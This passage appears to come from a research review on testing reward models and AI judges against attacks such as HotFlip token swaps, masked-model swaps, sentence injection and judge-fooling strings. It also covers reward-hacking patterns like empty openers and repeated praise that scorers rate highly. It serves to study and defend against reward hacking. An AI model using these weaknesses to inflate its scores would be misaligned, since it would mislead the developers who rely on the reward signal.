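Attack success rates also have practical problems as predictors of exploitability. The three editing attacks succeeded between 93% and 99% of the time against the unhardened 3-billion-parameter model that Tamber and colleagues trained. If several scorers fail that often, attack success rates can barely rank them, and the average number of edits an attack needs is more informative. Once developers harden a scorer against a particular test, its result on that test is no longer a guide to its other weaknesses.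 Sentence-injection training nearly eliminated successful injections, but masked-model swaps still succeeded 97.7% of the time.

Attack tests can also take a long time to run. The HotFlip test took about 24 hours on one H100 processor for each 3-billion-parameter reward model. Training a policy of the same size took about 20 hours on four L40S processors, which are slower. When a test takes that long, a developer might learn more from a trial training run. The search for strings that fool judges is much faster, taking under 40 minutes per judge and question set.

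On present evidence, a scorer that is fooled by a relevant attack should be investigated, but resisting one is only weak evidence that a scorer is safe. The process reward model that resisted inserted tokens still gave full marks to an empty opener. General-Verifier's apparent resistance is also a reason to check that the test extracts the scorer's verdict correctly.

The most informative tests probably use whole responses that a policy could write, including blank or truncated responses, stock openers, repeated praise, and fluent but bad responses from several language models. *HARVE* (2026) offers a benchmark of this general kind, with 1,203 pairs of good and hacked responses covering 13 patterns. It found severe failures on some patterns across eight reward models. It also found that the failures involve several directions in a model's internal state. One family of attacks would therefore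 be unlikely to reveal them all.

To test a sentiment classifier, a developer could have several language models continue the same half-written reviews, have readers label the continuations, and look for negative or irrelevant ones that the classifier scores above sincere praise. The comparison should focus on high-scoring text. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that for reinforcement learning, the best predictor was whether a reward model could tell excellent responses from middling ones. Using only responses from the model to be trained gave no consistent advantage.

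Masked-model swaps and paraphrases come next because they mostly produce readable text, provided that someone checks whether the meaning has changed. In the audit by Zang and colleagues, synonyms significantly lowered the confidence of 20 of the 26 reward models on chat prompts, compared with 11 for typos in the prompt. Character edits and gradient-guided token swaps are probably the least informative predictors, because policies rarely write such text. They can still be useful for hardening. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, high-strength HotFlip training reduced the success rate of masked-model swaps to 89.7%, the lowest of any method they tested against that attack.
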